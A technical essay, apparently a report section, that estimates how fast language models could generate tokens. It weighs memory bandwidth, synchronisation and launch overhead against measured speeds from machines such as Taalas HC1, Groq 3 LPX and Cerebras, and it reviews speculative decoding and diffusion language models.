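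A larger model is slower because it has more weights to read and usually more layers to synchronise. The extra weights alone lower speed by the cube root of model size, and Epoch AI finds that both effects together lower it by roughly the square root. By that rule, a model 50 times larger runs about seven times slower. The formula above gives a slowdown of more than ten times from Llama 3.1 8B to Llama 405B, which is about 50 times larger, so the rule is only approximate.

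Erdil's formula and LIMINAL give very different speed limits for large models. With 8-bit weights and HBM3e, Llama 405B reaches at most about 130 tokens per second in Erdil's formula and 776 in LIMINAL. Almost all of this sixfold gap comes from synchronisation. In Erdil's formula, one synchronisation among 128 chips takes about 21 microseconds, 14 times as long as in LIMINAL. Erdil based his figure on Nvidia's existing communication software, while LIMINAL's comes from the fastest links that engineers have demonstrated. The gap therefore roughly measures how much faster large models could run with better links and communication software.

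### The time it takes to start each operation

Even a single chip with no links to other chips can fall well short of its bandwidth limit. A GPU, the kind of general-purpose AI chip that Nvidia makes, runs a model as a series of small programs called kernels that each do one or a few operations. An ordinary processor beside the GPU launches each kernel. A launch takes only microseconds, but each token needs hundreds of launches.

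Chen timed three models of 7 to 8 billion weights on four Nvidia chips, with one user at a time. On one model, the H100 reached only 27% of its peak memory bandwidth, while the L4 reached 81%. The H100 reached 30% on Llama 3.1 8B. The L4 has less than a tenth of the H100's bandwidth, so it takes long enough to read the weights to hide most of the kernel launch time.

Chen attributes the H100's shortfall to launch overhead, and tested this with a feature that records the whole series of kernels once and then replays it without launching each separately. The H100 became 1.26 times as fast and the L4 only 1.03 times as fast, so launches matter more on the faster chip. But the H100's time per token fell only from 14.8 to 11.8 milliseconds, while reading the weights should take about 4. Avoiding separate launches therefore removed less than a third of the excess. Much of the rest may come from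 gaps between kernels, during which the chip reads nothing, and from kernels too small to use the full bandwidth.

Better software narrows the gap. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, ran Llama 3.1 8B on Nvidia's newer B300 with a popular serving program. Each token took 3.85 milliseconds, or about 52 times human speed, so the chip used about half its peak bandwidth. They also timed six smaller models. The smallest had a sixteenth of the weights but was only about three times as fast. A straight line through the times for the smallest and largest models implies that a model with no weights would still take 1.1 milliseconds per token, so no model on that setup could run much faster than 180 times human speed.

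Manohararajah and Thangarasa attribute most of the 1.1 milliseconds to software and on-chip scheduling. They inferred this from the pattern of timings rather than by measuring each cause. They are also designing a rival chip, so they have an interest in making GPUs look slow. They acknowledge that hand-tuned software could remove much of the fixed delay for a single user.

One such remedy is to combine all the work for a token into a single kernel that runs continuously. It needs no further launches, and it can fetch the next weights while calculating or waiting for other chips. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describe a system of this kind, TileRT, which reached up to 500 tokens per second per user on one server with GLM-5, a model of 744 billion weights. For GLM-5 at 4-bit precision, SemiAnalysis puts the bandwidth limit of a server with eight B200 chips at 3,047 tokens per second.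 TileRT ran the model at 8 bits, which halves the limit to about 1,500, so it still reached only a third of that limit.

### What engineering can remove and what physics fixes

A chip built for one model can have the order of operations wired in, so it doesn't need to launch them. Manohararajah and Thangarasa's design would also avoid separate memory, as the HC1 does, but its weights would be rewritable. Designers can also make better use of separate memory. In *RPU*, Adiletta, Wei and Brooks (2026) simulated a machine made of many small chips with unusually high memory bandwidth. For Llama 405B, its latency was up to 45 times lower than that of an H100 system with the same power.

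Chips can also read weights while they synchronise, because the order in which they need the weights is known in advance. Erdil notes that an H100 has about 50 megabytes of fast on-chip memory. One layer of Llama 3.1 8B takes up 436 megabytes at 16 bits per weight, so nine H100s could together load most of the next layer while they wait for each other's results. His formula ignores this overlap and adds the reading and synchronisation times together.

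Synchronisation takes at least as long as the signals take to travel between chips, however good the engineering. If every chip sends its partial sums directly to all the others, this minimum is the time for a single one-way trip. The table shows how fast Llama 3.1 8B could run with 96 synchronisations per token if nothing else took any time.

| Delay per synchronisation | Basis | Total per token | Highest speed-up |
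|---|---|---|---|
| 30 microseconds | Standard Nvidia software, eight H100s | 2.9 milliseconds | 69 |
| 1.5 microseconds | LIMINAL, large group | 144 microseconds | 1,400 |
| 490 nanoseconds | Light in glass fibre across a 100-metre hall | 47 microseconds | 4,300 |
| 200 nanoseconds | LIMINAL, small group | 19 microseconds | 10,000 |
| 9.8 nanoseconds | Light in glass fibre across a 2-metre rack | 0.94 microseconds | 210,000 |

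Within a rack, travel makes up only about 5% of even the 200-nanosecond delay, so engineers have a lot of room to shorten it. Across a data hall, travel takes a third of LIMINAL's 1.5 microseconds. A machine that splits every layer across a whole hall can run this model at no more than about 4,300 times human speed with glass fibre, or about 6,200 times with hollow-core fibre. To go faster, its designers would have to move the chips closer together or synchronise less often.

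The limits are lower for larger models. Llama 405B needs about four times as many synchronisations, so its speed-up could be at most about 54,000 across a rack and 1,100 across a hall connected by glass fibre. Speculative decoding, which checks several guessed tokens in one pass, spreads each delay over more than one token but doesn't shorten it.

### What extra speed costs

Running a model faster usually makes each token more expensive. At the H100 rental price of $2 an hour that Erdil uses, a single user with one chip gets at most 209 tokens per second from Llama 3.1 8B, for about $2.70 per million tokens. With 11 chips, the same user gets 970 tokens per second, which is 4.6 times as fast, for about $6.30 per million, which is 2.4 times the price.

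Erdil finds that, for a large group of chips, running a model at the highest possible speed costs about three times as much per token as running it as cheaply as possible. At that speed, the chips spend about two-thirds of their time synchronising and a third on useful work. Adding more chips beyond this point raises the cost and slows the model down.

The threefold figure assumes that many users share the machine. An H100 can do about 300 operations for each byte it reads, so it can serve about 300 users each time it reads the model's 16-bit weights. If that many people shared the 11-chip machine, and their texts were short enough for the attention cache not to matter, a million tokens would cost about 2 cents instead of $6.30. Having the machine to oneself therefore adds far more to the cost than its speed does.

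When texts are short, a system can serve more people at once with very little loss of speed. Davies and colleagues calculate that doing this with a 70-billion-weight Llama slows it from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens per second per user but produces almost 30 times as many tokens for the same energy. For large models more generally, Sankaralingam says that accepting 5 to 10% less speed makes a system more than five times as efficient.

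Manohararajah and Thangarasa found a much worse trade-off when they ran Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, on a B300. With one user, each token took 2.15 milliseconds and 994 millijoules. With 16 users, each user waited 6.35 milliseconds per token and the energy fell to 347 millijoules per token, so speed per user and energy per token both fell to about a third. The attention cache explains most of the difference. The chip can read the weights once for all users, but it has to read each user's cache separately. Each user's text of about 16,000 tokens needed a 1.9-gigabyte cache, almost as large as the weights, which took up about 2 gigabytes.

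## Checking the estimates against the fastest machines built

The fastest machines of 2026 run Llama 3.1 8B far more slowly than physical limits allow, but one of them comes close to a published estimate for models spread over many chips.

### Language models in 2026

Taalas's HC1 has the highest published speed, about 17,000 tokens per second for one user of Llama 3.1 8B, which Taalas measured in its own labs. Outsiders who tried the company's public chatbot got slightly lower speeds. heise online reached almost 16,000 tokens per second, and CNX Software received a book outline of about 1,000 tokens in 0.064 seconds, based on the speed the chatbot displayed.

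The figures for several other machines come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that sends standard requests to AI services and times the answers. It measured 3,431 tokens per second on Groq 3 LPX, a rack of NVIDIA chips, running Google's 31-billion-weight Gemma 4. It also measured Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights, on Cerebras's wafer-sized chips, and Cerebras (2026) reports the result as 981 tokens per second.

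Some companies have published only their own figures. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) reports that Cerebras runs OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second. StorageReview's *Cerebras CS-4* gives the company's claim that its newest system runs the open model GPT-OSS 120B at more than 4,400. *Real-time LLM Inference on Standard GPUs* (NicoConstant) reports 3,000 from the start-up Kog, which wrote special software to run a small coding model on ordinary AI chips. For comparison, Cerebras lists Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash at 181, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at around 60.

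| Model | Hardware | Measured by | Prompt, in tokens | Tokens per second | Speed-up | Time per token | Time per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Taalas HC1 | Taalas | 1,000 | 17,000 | 3,400 | 59 µs | 1.8 µs |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Cerebras CS-4 | Cerebras | Not given | 4,400 | 880 | 227 µs | 6.3 µs |
| Gemma 4 31B | Groq 3 LPX | Artificial Analysis | 100,000 | 3,431 | 690 | 291 µs | 4.9 µs |
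| Kog's 2B model | Ordinary AI chips | Kog | Not given | 3,000 | 600 | 333 µs | Not given |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Cerebras | Artificial Analysis | 1,000 | 1,936 | 390 | 517 µs | 16 µs |
| Kimi K2.6, 1 trillion | Cerebras CS-3 | Artificial Analysis | 10,000 | 981 | 200 | 1.0 ms | 17 µs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cerebras CS-3 | Cerebras | Not given | up to 750 | 150 | 1.3 ms | Not public |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Nvidia H200 | Nvidia | 1,000 | 230 | 46 | 4.3 ms | 136 µs |
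| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google's service | Artificial Analysis | 10,000 | 181 | 36 | 5.5 ms | Not public |
| Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Ordinary services | Artificial Analysis | 10,000 | about 60 | 12 | 17 ms | Not public |

(One microsecond, µs, is a thousandth of a millisecond, ms. The layer counts are 32 for Llama 3.1 8B, 36 for GPT-OSS 120B, 60 for Gemma 4 31B and 61 for Kimi K2.6.)

The times per layer are averages. Cerebras uses speculative decoding for Kimi K2.6, so one pass can confirm several guessed tokens. If a pass yields three tokens on average, each layer takes three times as long as the table shows.

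The rows for Llama 3.1 8B give the best comparison of hardware, because the model stays almost the same. The HC1 is 74 times as fast as the H200, a successor to the H100 with more memory bandwidth. The H200 can read 4.8 terabytes per second, which limits it to 300 tokens per second with 16-bit weights, so at 230 it is near that limit. Cerebras's wafer could read all the weights in about a microsecond but takes 517 microseconds per token, so most of that time must go to something other than reading weights.

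Manohararajah and Thangarasa inferred that a B300 has a fixed delay of 1.1 milliseconds per token, even for a model with no weights. Kog produces a whole token in a third of a millisecond on similar hardware, so that delay came largely from software, as they suspected. Kog's rate of about 3,000 tokens per second could still rise, because a server with eight H200s could in practice read the 4 gigabytes of weights in its model about 7,700 times per second.

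Faster machines are planned, but their speeds have not yet been demonstrated. Taalas planned to deploy its second-generation chip, HC2, this winter, and Bajic says only that it will be faster than HC1. Wccftech reports that Taalas claims 12,000 tokens per second per user for DeepSeek R1 on 30 chips. That model has 671 billion weights, or about 22 billion per chip. HC1 holds only 8 billion and HC2 is meant to hold about 20 billion, so the figure is probably a projection for HC2.

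### Where the HC1's 59 microseconds may go

A million-fold speed-up allows 200 nanoseconds per token, and the HC1 takes about 300 times as long. It takes about 65 times as long as the 900 nanoseconds estimated for a version of the same model with fast gates, a patch of silicon for each layer and good liquid cooling. Taalas has not disclosed the chip's clock rate or how its circuits work in detail, so any explanation of the gap is partly guesswork.

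The most likely cause is that the HC1 reuses the same adders many times for each token. It has between six and seven transistors per weight, and a circuit that adds three single bits usually takes 24 to 28, so the chip can't have a separate adder for every weight. It has to feed each list of numbers into the adders in portions and accumulate the sums over many clock ticks.

By a rough calculation, this could account for nearly all the time. At 1 GHz, the HC1 would have about 1,840 ticks per layer. The matrices in a layer take in three lists of 4,096 numbers and one of 14,336, which makes 26,624 numbers if each shared input is counted once. If the chip fed in 16 numbers per tick, it would need 1,664 of those ticks. A different clock rate would change how many numbers the chip had to feed in per tick, but not the argument.

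Attention probably takes some of the time too, since the chip has to read stored keys and values for every token. CNX Software saw almost 20,000 tokens per second when it asked for the sum of two and two, and 15,000 to 16,000 on ordinary questions, which would fit attention taking longer as the text grows. But Taalas measured 17,000 with a thousand tokens of input and a thousand of output, so length can't be the whole explanation. Choosing each token from 128,000 scores also takes time. If an ordinary processor outside the chip makes that choice, every token has to wait for data to travel to that processor and back, which could easily take a microsecond or more.

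Heat doesn't seem to limit the HC1's speed. The chip gives off about 25 watts per square centimetre and needs no liquid cooling. Even if serving one user takes all its power, better cooling would allow it to run about four times as fast. The designers seem to have chosen density and low cost over the shortest possible delay, so the 3,400 times human speed it reached with a small model is not a limit.

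### How Groq 3 LPX shortens the wait between chips

A hardwired chip avoids both separate memory and links between chips, but most large models need several chips. Groq, the start-up whose technology NVIDIA licensed in December 2025, designed its processors so that communication between them is as predictable as the arithmetic. A Groq 3 LPX rack has 256 of these chips. Each stores its share of the model in half a gigabyte of SRAM, so the rack holds 128 gigabytes and needs no separate memory. According to NVIDIA's specifications, the chips can together read 40,000 terabytes per second. At that rate, reading all of Gemma 4's weights at 16 bits would take about 1.6 microseconds, or half a percent of the time per token.

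The rest is mostly coordination. As with the H100s, each transfer is small when there is only one user, so most of the delay comes from preparing the transfer. According to NVIDIA, preparation involves picking a link, getting the sender and receiver ready, and resolving any conflict with other traffic.

Groq settles all of this before the program starts. The compiler, the software that translates the model into instructions for the chips, schedules what every chip and link in the rack will do on each clock tick. A chip then sends its data on the planned tick without sending a request first, and the receiving chip uses the data on the tick when it arrives. No two transfers compete for the same link, because the compiler has given them different times or routes.

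This only works if every operation takes a known number of ticks. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX* explains that Groq left out the parts of a processor that react to events as they happen, such as hardware that reorders instructions. It also left out layered caches, which are small, fast memories that may or may not hold the number a program needs. On an ordinary chip, a read that misses the cache takes much longer than one that hits it, so no compiler can calculate exactly when the result will be ready.

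The timetable also lets the rack send results before a stage has finished. Each column of a matrix gives one number of the output, and a chip can work through the columns in groups of 320. As soon as a group is ready, the chip sends its 320 bytes of results over the links while starting on the next group. If the chip waited to finish the whole matrix, the links would sit idle during the arithmetic and the arithmetic circuits would sit idle during the transfer.

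LIMINAL, an Nvidia study, allows 1.5 microseconds for each synchronisation in a large group of chips. With three synchronisations in each of 60 layers, Gemma 4 would spend 270 microseconds per token on synchronisation, which would limit it to 3,700 tokens per second. Groq 3 LPX reached 3,431 tokens per second, close to that limit, but the agreement may be accidental because Nvidia does not say whether its system guessed tokens in advance.

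There are signs that the system did guess. The rack was about equally fast with 10,000 and 100,000 tokens of context, as one would expect from a fixed timetable. Yet on a set of coding problems, the same model reached a median of 4,767 tokens per second, and a fifth of the problems ran at over 5,500. A text's content should not change how long a scheduled pass takes, but it does change how many guesses are right, and code is often easy to guess. Part of the difference could also come from how each test counts tokens. If the system did guess, each pass takes longer than 291 microseconds and the links are slower than the comparison with LIMINAL implies.

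Models with trillions of weights don't fit in one rack. At 4 bits per weight, 2 trillion weights would fill eight racks, with no room left for the attention cache. For such models, NVIDIA plans to run attention on Rubin chips, which have more memory, and the feed-forward work on the Groq chips. Data then has to travel between the racks for each full-attention layer, and NVIDIA has so far published only a projection of the speed.

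### Doubling the clock on a wafer

Cerebras places different layers on different wafers and passes each token from one wafer to the next, so the links matter less than in a design that splits every layer. At 4 bits per weight, Kimi K2.6 takes up about 500 gigabytes. Each wafer has 44 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least 12 wafers. Xie, Shan and Chu (2026) report in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* that a transfer between wafers in the older CS-3 system takes 5 microseconds. Twelve transfers add 60 microseconds, or at most 6% of the time per token.

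Transfers between wafers take a larger share of the time per token as models grow. Cerebras (2026), extrapolating from internal tests, says its new CS-4 can run models with over 10 trillion weights at more than 1,000 tokens per second. Such a model would need at least 114 wafers at 4 bits per weight. With the old links, transfers alone would take 570 of the 1,000 microseconds available for each token. The CS-4's direct links take 2 microseconds per transfer, which reduces the total to about 230. The links therefore don't rule out the claim, but nobody has published a measurement.

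The CS-4 is also a rare test of a faster clock, because its chip is otherwise unchanged. The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* cites an estimate that the clock rose from about 1.4 to 2.8 GHz. Memory bandwidth also doubled. But speed on GPT-OSS 120B rose by less than 50%, from the 3,000 tokens per second that Cerebras announced in August 2025 to just over 4,400. If the two figures are comparable, over a third of the original time per token did not depend on the clock.

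Power per wafer almost doubled from the CS-3 to the CS-4, whereas it would have grown eightfold if voltage had risen in proportion to the clock. Xie and colleagues give 23 kilowatts for a CS-3 and 125 to 135 kilowatts for a CS-4 rack with three wafers. Cerebras evidently didn't have to raise the voltage much. It also moved the pumps out of the rack, so the CS-4 figure leaves out their power. The CS-4 rack uses up to 97 watts per square centimetre of wafer, which supports the earlier estimate that current cooling can remove about 100 watts per square centimetre from a whole machine.

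Speed forecasts for these systems should be discounted somewhat. Xie and colleagues expect the CS-4 to run leading models at nearly 4,000 tokens per second and give a figure of 2,000 for the CS-3, but Cerebras serves GPT-5.6 Sol on the CS-3 at no more than 750. Xie and colleagues also put the theoretical limit for ordinary AI chips at 200 tokens per second per user, although their own outlet, SemiAnalysis, had just reported up to 500 with the TileRT software. Cerebras promises up to 10,000 for its next system, due in 2027, according to ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Talks Going Rack-Scale with Their WSEs at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

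### Neural networks that answer in nanoseconds

Much smaller neural networks already finish within the time a million-fold speed-up would allow for one token of Llama 3.1 8B. They help select which particle collisions to record at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where bunches of protons cross every 25 nanoseconds. The detectors produce far too much data to keep, and their electronics can hold each event for only a few microseconds until a first filter selects or rejects it.

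The filter runs on FPGAs, chips whose logic a customer can rewire after manufacture. *Fast inference of deep neural networks in FPGAs for particle physics* (Duarte and colleagues, 2018) describes a network that classifies jets, the sprays of particles from a collision. The network takes in 16 numbers, passes them through layers of 64, 32 and 32 neurons, and produces 5 scores. It has only 4,256 weights, so most multiplications can have their own circuits. It produces an answer in about 100 nanoseconds, or about 25 per matrix stage.

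Four of the smallest possible matrix multiplications in a row take 18 microseconds on an A100, so the FPGA is about 180 times as fast. Its clock runs at 200 MHz, a seventh of the A100's speed, but it finishes sooner because it keeps every weight next to the circuit that uses it and has no programs to launch.

Other designs are faster still. In *LogicNets* (2020), Umuroglu and colleagues gave each neuron only a few inputs of a few bits each, so a table can list the neuron's output for every possible combination of inputs. The circuit looks up each output instead of multiplying and adding, and the whole network takes less than 15 nanoseconds. The method doesn't extend to ordinary language models, because the table doubles in size with every additional input bit, and a neuron with 4,096 inputs would need a table too large to build.

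These networks show that a few nanoseconds per layer is realistic even on reprogrammable chips, which are slower than custom ones. But the jet classifier has almost two million times fewer weights than Llama 3.1 8B. Its signals travel a short way and its sums have at most 64 terms, so it avoids most of the delay from distance and some of the delay from addition. It is good evidence for the estimates of gate delay but provides little evidence about the other estimates.

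### Hardware for one unavoidable chain

Cryptographers have a purer example of a sequential computation. In 1999 Ronald Rivest of MIT published LCS35, a time-lock puzzle meant to take 35 years. A solver starts with the number 2, squares it, divides the result by a fixed number *n* and keeps the remainder, then squares that, and so on about 80 trillion times:

*x* → *x*² mod *n*

Here *n* is about 2,000 bits long and the product of two secret primes. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut, as Rivest did to set the puzzle. Nobody knows a practical way for anyone else to skip steps, and dividing the squarings among many computers doesn't help because each squaring needs the previous remainder.

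Rivest allowed for faster hardware, expecting clocks to reach about 10 GHz by 2012 and chips to become another five times as fast by 2034. Clocks never reached 10 GHz, but Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, still solved the puzzle 15 years early, in April 2019, after about three and a half years on one core of an ordinary desktop processor. Each squaring averaged 1.4 microseconds, or roughly 5,000 clock ticks. Rivest's forecast had focused on clock speed, but processors also came to do more arithmetic per tick and programmers wrote better software.

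A second team, led by Simon Peffers, was close behind. It had started only that spring, using an FPGA, and expected to need about two months in total, or roughly 65 nanoseconds per squaring. The FPGA was about 20 times as fast as the desktop processor.

Its design, by Erdinç Öztürk, addresses the two slow parts of each step, carrying and division. When a circuit adds numbers 2,000 bits long, a carry may have to ripple from one end to the other. Öztürk's circuit splits each number into short pieces and gives every piece a spare bit, so a carry only has to move to the neighbouring piece and the rest can be left until the next squaring. The circuit avoids division by storing a table of remainders for the high-order pieces, which it looks up all at once and adds to the low-order part.

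Interest in such circuits grew because of verifiable delay functions, calculations that take a known minimum time but whose results anyone can check quickly. Blockchain developers wanted to use them to generate random numbers that nobody can work out early and manipulate. This is safe only if an attacker with a large budget can't do the calculation much faster than everyone else. In 2019 an alliance that included the Ethereum Foundation offered prize money for faster squaring on FPGAs. Competitors cut the time to square a 1,024-bit number from about 50 nanoseconds to under 30.

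Skilled engineers with a financial incentive made squaring about 20 times faster than on a desktop processor, and the contest added less than another factor of two. Custom chips would be faster than FPGAs, perhaps ten times faster, because the additions in one squaring resemble those in a long dot product and need only a nanosecond or two of gate delay. The HC1's 74-fold gain over the H200 is larger than the gain from FPGAs because the H200 spends most of its time fetching weights, whereas a squaring needs so little data that a desktop processor never has to wait for memory.

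### How to read a speed claim

Companies can quote total output, speed per user or both. For its 2027 system, Cerebras quotes up to 3 million tokens per megawatt and up to 10,000 tokens per second per user. Operators usually have to trade one for the other, so the system may not reach both maximums at once.

Even a speed per user leaves out the wait before the first token. Artificial Analysis' *Groq*, a page about Groq's public service, lists 645 tokens per second for Llama 3.1 8B, but 0.88 seconds before the answer begins. A 100-token answer would therefore take about 1.04 seconds, an average of 97 tokens per second including the wait. The delay may include network travel and queuing as well as reading the prompt.

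Reasoning models also take longer to respond than the length of the visible answer suggests, because they write out intermediate steps first. Cerebras says Kimi K2.6 needed 5.6 seconds to read a 10,000-token prompt, reason and write 500 tokens. At 981 tokens per second, writing those 500 tokens takes only about half a second.

Work done outside the model also reduces the overall speed-up. The Next Web says GPT-5.6 Sol runs about 14 times as fast on Cerebras hardware. On GDP-Val, a set of office tasks, Er reports that it finished 5.6 times as fast. If the 14-fold figure holds for those tasks, Amdahl's law implies that generating text took up about 88% of the original time. The rest, such as running tools, did not speed up, so even an infinitely fast chip would finish these tasks only about nine times as fast.

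Comparisons between different models need even more care. Er finds that Sol on Cerebras produces output 11 times as fast as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but finished the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic test, only seven times as fast. The models may have written different numbers of tokens and spent different amounts of time on other steps. The time to a correct answer is a more useful measure of how fast an AI can think than either of these speeds.

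If a system guesses tokens in advance, its speed depends on how predictable the text is. It is fair to count the guessed tokens in the speed, because the user does get the text sooner, but a company that reports a speed only for code may be showing its best case.

Low precision and short contexts can also make a machine look faster. The HC1's low-precision weights reduce its output quality somewhat, while Cerebras keeps Kimi K2.6's own 4-bit weights and calculates with 16-bit numbers. Taalas tested with prompts a hundredth as long as those in the main Groq 3 LPX test. Long contexts also need so much memory that operators may restrict them. Xie and colleagues expect GPT-5.6 Sol to run on Cerebras with a context of 256,000 tokens instead of the full million.

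Finally, a claimed speed-up depends on the baseline used. Cerebras says the CS-4 is up to 30 times as fast as systems built from ordinary AI chips, based on running GPT-OSS 120B at 4,400 tokens per second. That implies a baseline of about 147 tokens per second. MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* (2026) lists a median of 358 for the same model in June 2026. The CS-4 is about 12 times as fast as that median.

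## Getting the answer in fewer sequential steps

Switching speed, distance and heat limit how quickly a machine can complete one forward pass. The time to an answer also depends on how many passes the answer takes:

time to an answer = tokens needed ÷ tokens per pass × time per pass

Ordinary generation yields one token per pass. Speculative decoding and diffusion language models yield more, and shorter reasoning reduces the number of tokens needed. None of these methods shortens the pass. If a machine takes 900 nanoseconds per pass, getting three tokens from each pass triples its speed, provided the pass takes no longer.

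### Speculative decoding

A language model can check guessed tokens faster than it can generate its own, because it can process the guesses all at once, like a prompt. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model (the drafter) generates several tokens, and the large model then computes its probabilities at every position in one pass. The system keeps the drafted tokens before the first one it rejects, replaces that one, and starts drafting again from there. If it rejects none, the same pass supplies one extra token.

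Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, give a formula for the average yield. If the drafter proposes *γ* tokens and the system accepts each with the same probability *α*, then

tokens per pass = (1 − *α*^(*γ* + 1)) ÷ (1 − *α*)

With five drafted tokens and an acceptance rate of 80%, this comes to 3.69. Longer drafts can't raise it above 1 ÷ (1 − *α*), or 5, because sooner or later the system rejects a token. Drafting also takes time, so the gain has to be divided by 1 + *γc*, where *c* is the time for one drafter pass as a fraction of the time for one large-model pass. When *c* is 5%, the gain falls from 3.69 to 2.95.

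In practice the acceptance rate varies along the draft. *Factorization-Guided Training and Inference for Diffusion-Drafted Speculative Decoding* (2026) gives a more general formula: the expected number of tokens per pass is one plus the sum of the chances that the draft is accepted through each position. Suppose the acceptance rates for five tokens are 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50%, each assuming the earlier tokens were accepted. The chances that the draft is accepted through each position are then 90, 72, 50, 30 and 15%, so a pass yields about 3.6 tokens on average. Applying the first token's 90% to all five would predict 4.7.

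Speculative decoding produces text with the same probabilities as the large model alone, so a bad drafter wastes time but does not lower quality. If the large model finds a drafted token at least as likely as the drafter did, the system keeps it. Otherwise, the system keeps it with a probability equal to the large model's probability for that token divided by the drafter's. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, A and B. The drafter gives each 50%, while the large model gives A 30% and B 70%. The drafter proposes A half the time and the system keeps it in 60% of those cases, so A appears 30% of the time. The system always keeps B when the drafter proposes it, which accounts for another 50%. The remaining 20% are rejections of A. The system draws replacements only from tokens that the drafter proposes less often than the large model would, so all of these become B, which brings B to 70%.

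Erdil found acceptance rates of 70 to 90% for pairs of Llama models. He estimates that at 80%, drafting with an 8B model makes the 70B Llama 66% faster and the 405B twice as fast for the same cost per token. The larger models run faster because the chips read the weights and synchronise once for several tokens instead of once for each. *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports a lower rate, 54%, for a 1B model drafting for a 7B one. With five drafted tokens, that would give about 2.1 tokens per pass.

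### Drafting a whole block at once

Most drafters also write one token at a time, so longer drafts take longer. Chen, Liang and Liu (2026) report in *DFlash* that this limited earlier methods to a speed-up of about two to three times. Their drafter has only five layers and fills in a block of blank positions in one pass. It also receives some of the large model's internal numbers, which contain hints about the tokens to come.

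They tested DFlash on Llama 3.1 8B with an Nvidia B200 chip. Without drafting, a single user got about 245 tokens per second, or 49 times human speed. With DFlash, each pass yielded 3.7 to 4.9 tokens and the text arrived 2.2 to 2.8 times as fast, or 108 to 137 times human speed. The speed rose less than the tokens per pass because each round of drafting and checking took about 1.7 to 1.8 times as long as an ordinary pass. With 32 users, DFlash made the text arrive only 1.4 to 1.8 times as fast, because the chip had less spare computing capacity for checking guesses.

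Chen and colleagues also report a gain of just over six times on maths problems, but with a different model, Qwen3-8B. The gain was 5.1 times on the same kind of problem with software designed for serving many users.

*XPress* (2026) explains that block drafting is weak because the drafter chooses all its tokens at once, while the check goes from left to right and stops at the first mismatch. Newer drafters make quick corrections to the block before the check. *Wavefront* (2026) compares two of them, each drafting 15 tokens at a time. XPress yields 6.9 tokens per pass and Wavefront 6.7, but Wavefront is 2.6% faster overall because its drafting takes less time. Gains still shrink when many users share a chip. *SpecPilot* (2026) finds that DFlash2 is 3.4 times as fast as plain generation with one request, but only 1.9 times as fast with 24.

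Multi-token prediction trains a model, or a small drafter attached to it, to predict several tokens ahead. *Beneath the Tokens* (2026) describes a system in which the main model then checks these predictions, as in other speculative decoding. This method raised the speed of Google's Gemma 4 26B on one H100 from 204 to 303 tokens per second, a gain of about 1.5 times. Gemma 4 26B is a mixture-of-experts model in which different tokens use different experts, so checking several tokens means reading more weights than checking one.

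### Diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts from a block of noise and refines all its tokens together. In 2025 LLaDA, an early large model of this kind, roughly matched Llama 3.1 8B, according to Chen and colleagues. But fully parallel models had to fix the length of the text in advance and made poor use of the attention cache. Generating the text one block at a time avoids both problems.

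DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind made by retraining Gemma 4 26B, works this way. It fills a block with 256 random tokens and revises them in about 12 passes, or roughly 20 tokens per pass (*DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, 2026). Each pass takes 13.6 milliseconds, compared with 4.9 for ordinary generation, partly because the 256 tokens use about 84 experts per layer instead of 8. The model writes 1,479 tokens per second on one H100, about 300 times human speed.

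Other diffusion models reach similar speeds. Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2* gives 1,009 tokens per second for its commercial model, although Google DeepMind measured only about 600 through the model's public service. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) shows a diffusion model at roughly 1,200 tokens per second, several times as fast as ordinary models of similar quality. *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that a single speed can mislead, because using fewer passes makes the same model faster but its text worse.

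Quality suffers because the model picks each token in a pass independently of the others it picks in that pass. If "blue moon" and "red sunset" would both fit, it may write "blue sunset". Later passes can fix some of these mistakes, but not all.

The table averages Google DeepMind's results over seven tests of maths, science and coding. The time is the number of tokens divided by the speed, and excludes the time spent reading the prompt.

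| Model and mode | Tokens per second | Tokens per answer | Time per answer | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 with multi-token prediction | 303 | 7,207 | 24 seconds | 89.3 |
| The same, reasoning off | 303 | 1,816 | 6.0 seconds | 83.9 |
| DiffusionGemma, one token at a time | 204 | 5,184 | 25 seconds | 86.3 |
| DiffusionGemma | 1,479 | 4,001 | 2.7 seconds | 80.8 |
| The same, reasoning off | 1,512 | 829 | 0.5 seconds | 72.6 |

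Retraining Gemma 4 into the diffusion model DiffusionGemma lowered its score by three points, even when it wrote one token at a time. Writing in parallel lowered the score by another five or six points, though some of that drop may come from its shorter answers. DiffusionGemma writes almost five times as fast as Gemma 4. But Gemma 4 with reasoning off scores slightly higher than DiffusionGemma and takes 6.0 seconds, compared with 2.7 for DiffusionGemma, so at similar quality DiffusionGemma is only about 2.2 times as fast. It also loses its advantage in total output once about 32 requests share a chip.

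Diffusion can speed up an ordinary model without lowering its quality. *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion* (Liu, 2026) adds a small set of diffusion weights to an existing model. These weights propose several tokens at once while preserving the original model's probabilities. The resulting models, called Uno, are up to three times as fast as the originals. An 8B version also beat DiffusionGemma and Mercury 2 on every benchmark tested in tool use, coding and long-context reasoning.

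### Shorter reasoning

Leaving out some of a reasoning model's intermediate steps saves time on any hardware, but how much accuracy the model loses depends on the problem. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths questions, turning reasoning off shortened DiffusionGemma's answers from 883 tokens to 298 and lowered its score by only half a point. On AIME, a hard maths competition for school students, turning it off shortened the answers from 6,445 tokens to 1,309 but lowered the score from 69 to 51.

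A model that answers easy questions briefly and saves long reasoning for hard ones would answer sooner on average without losing much accuracy. The speed-up would be smallest on hard problems, where people are most likely to want a fast AI.

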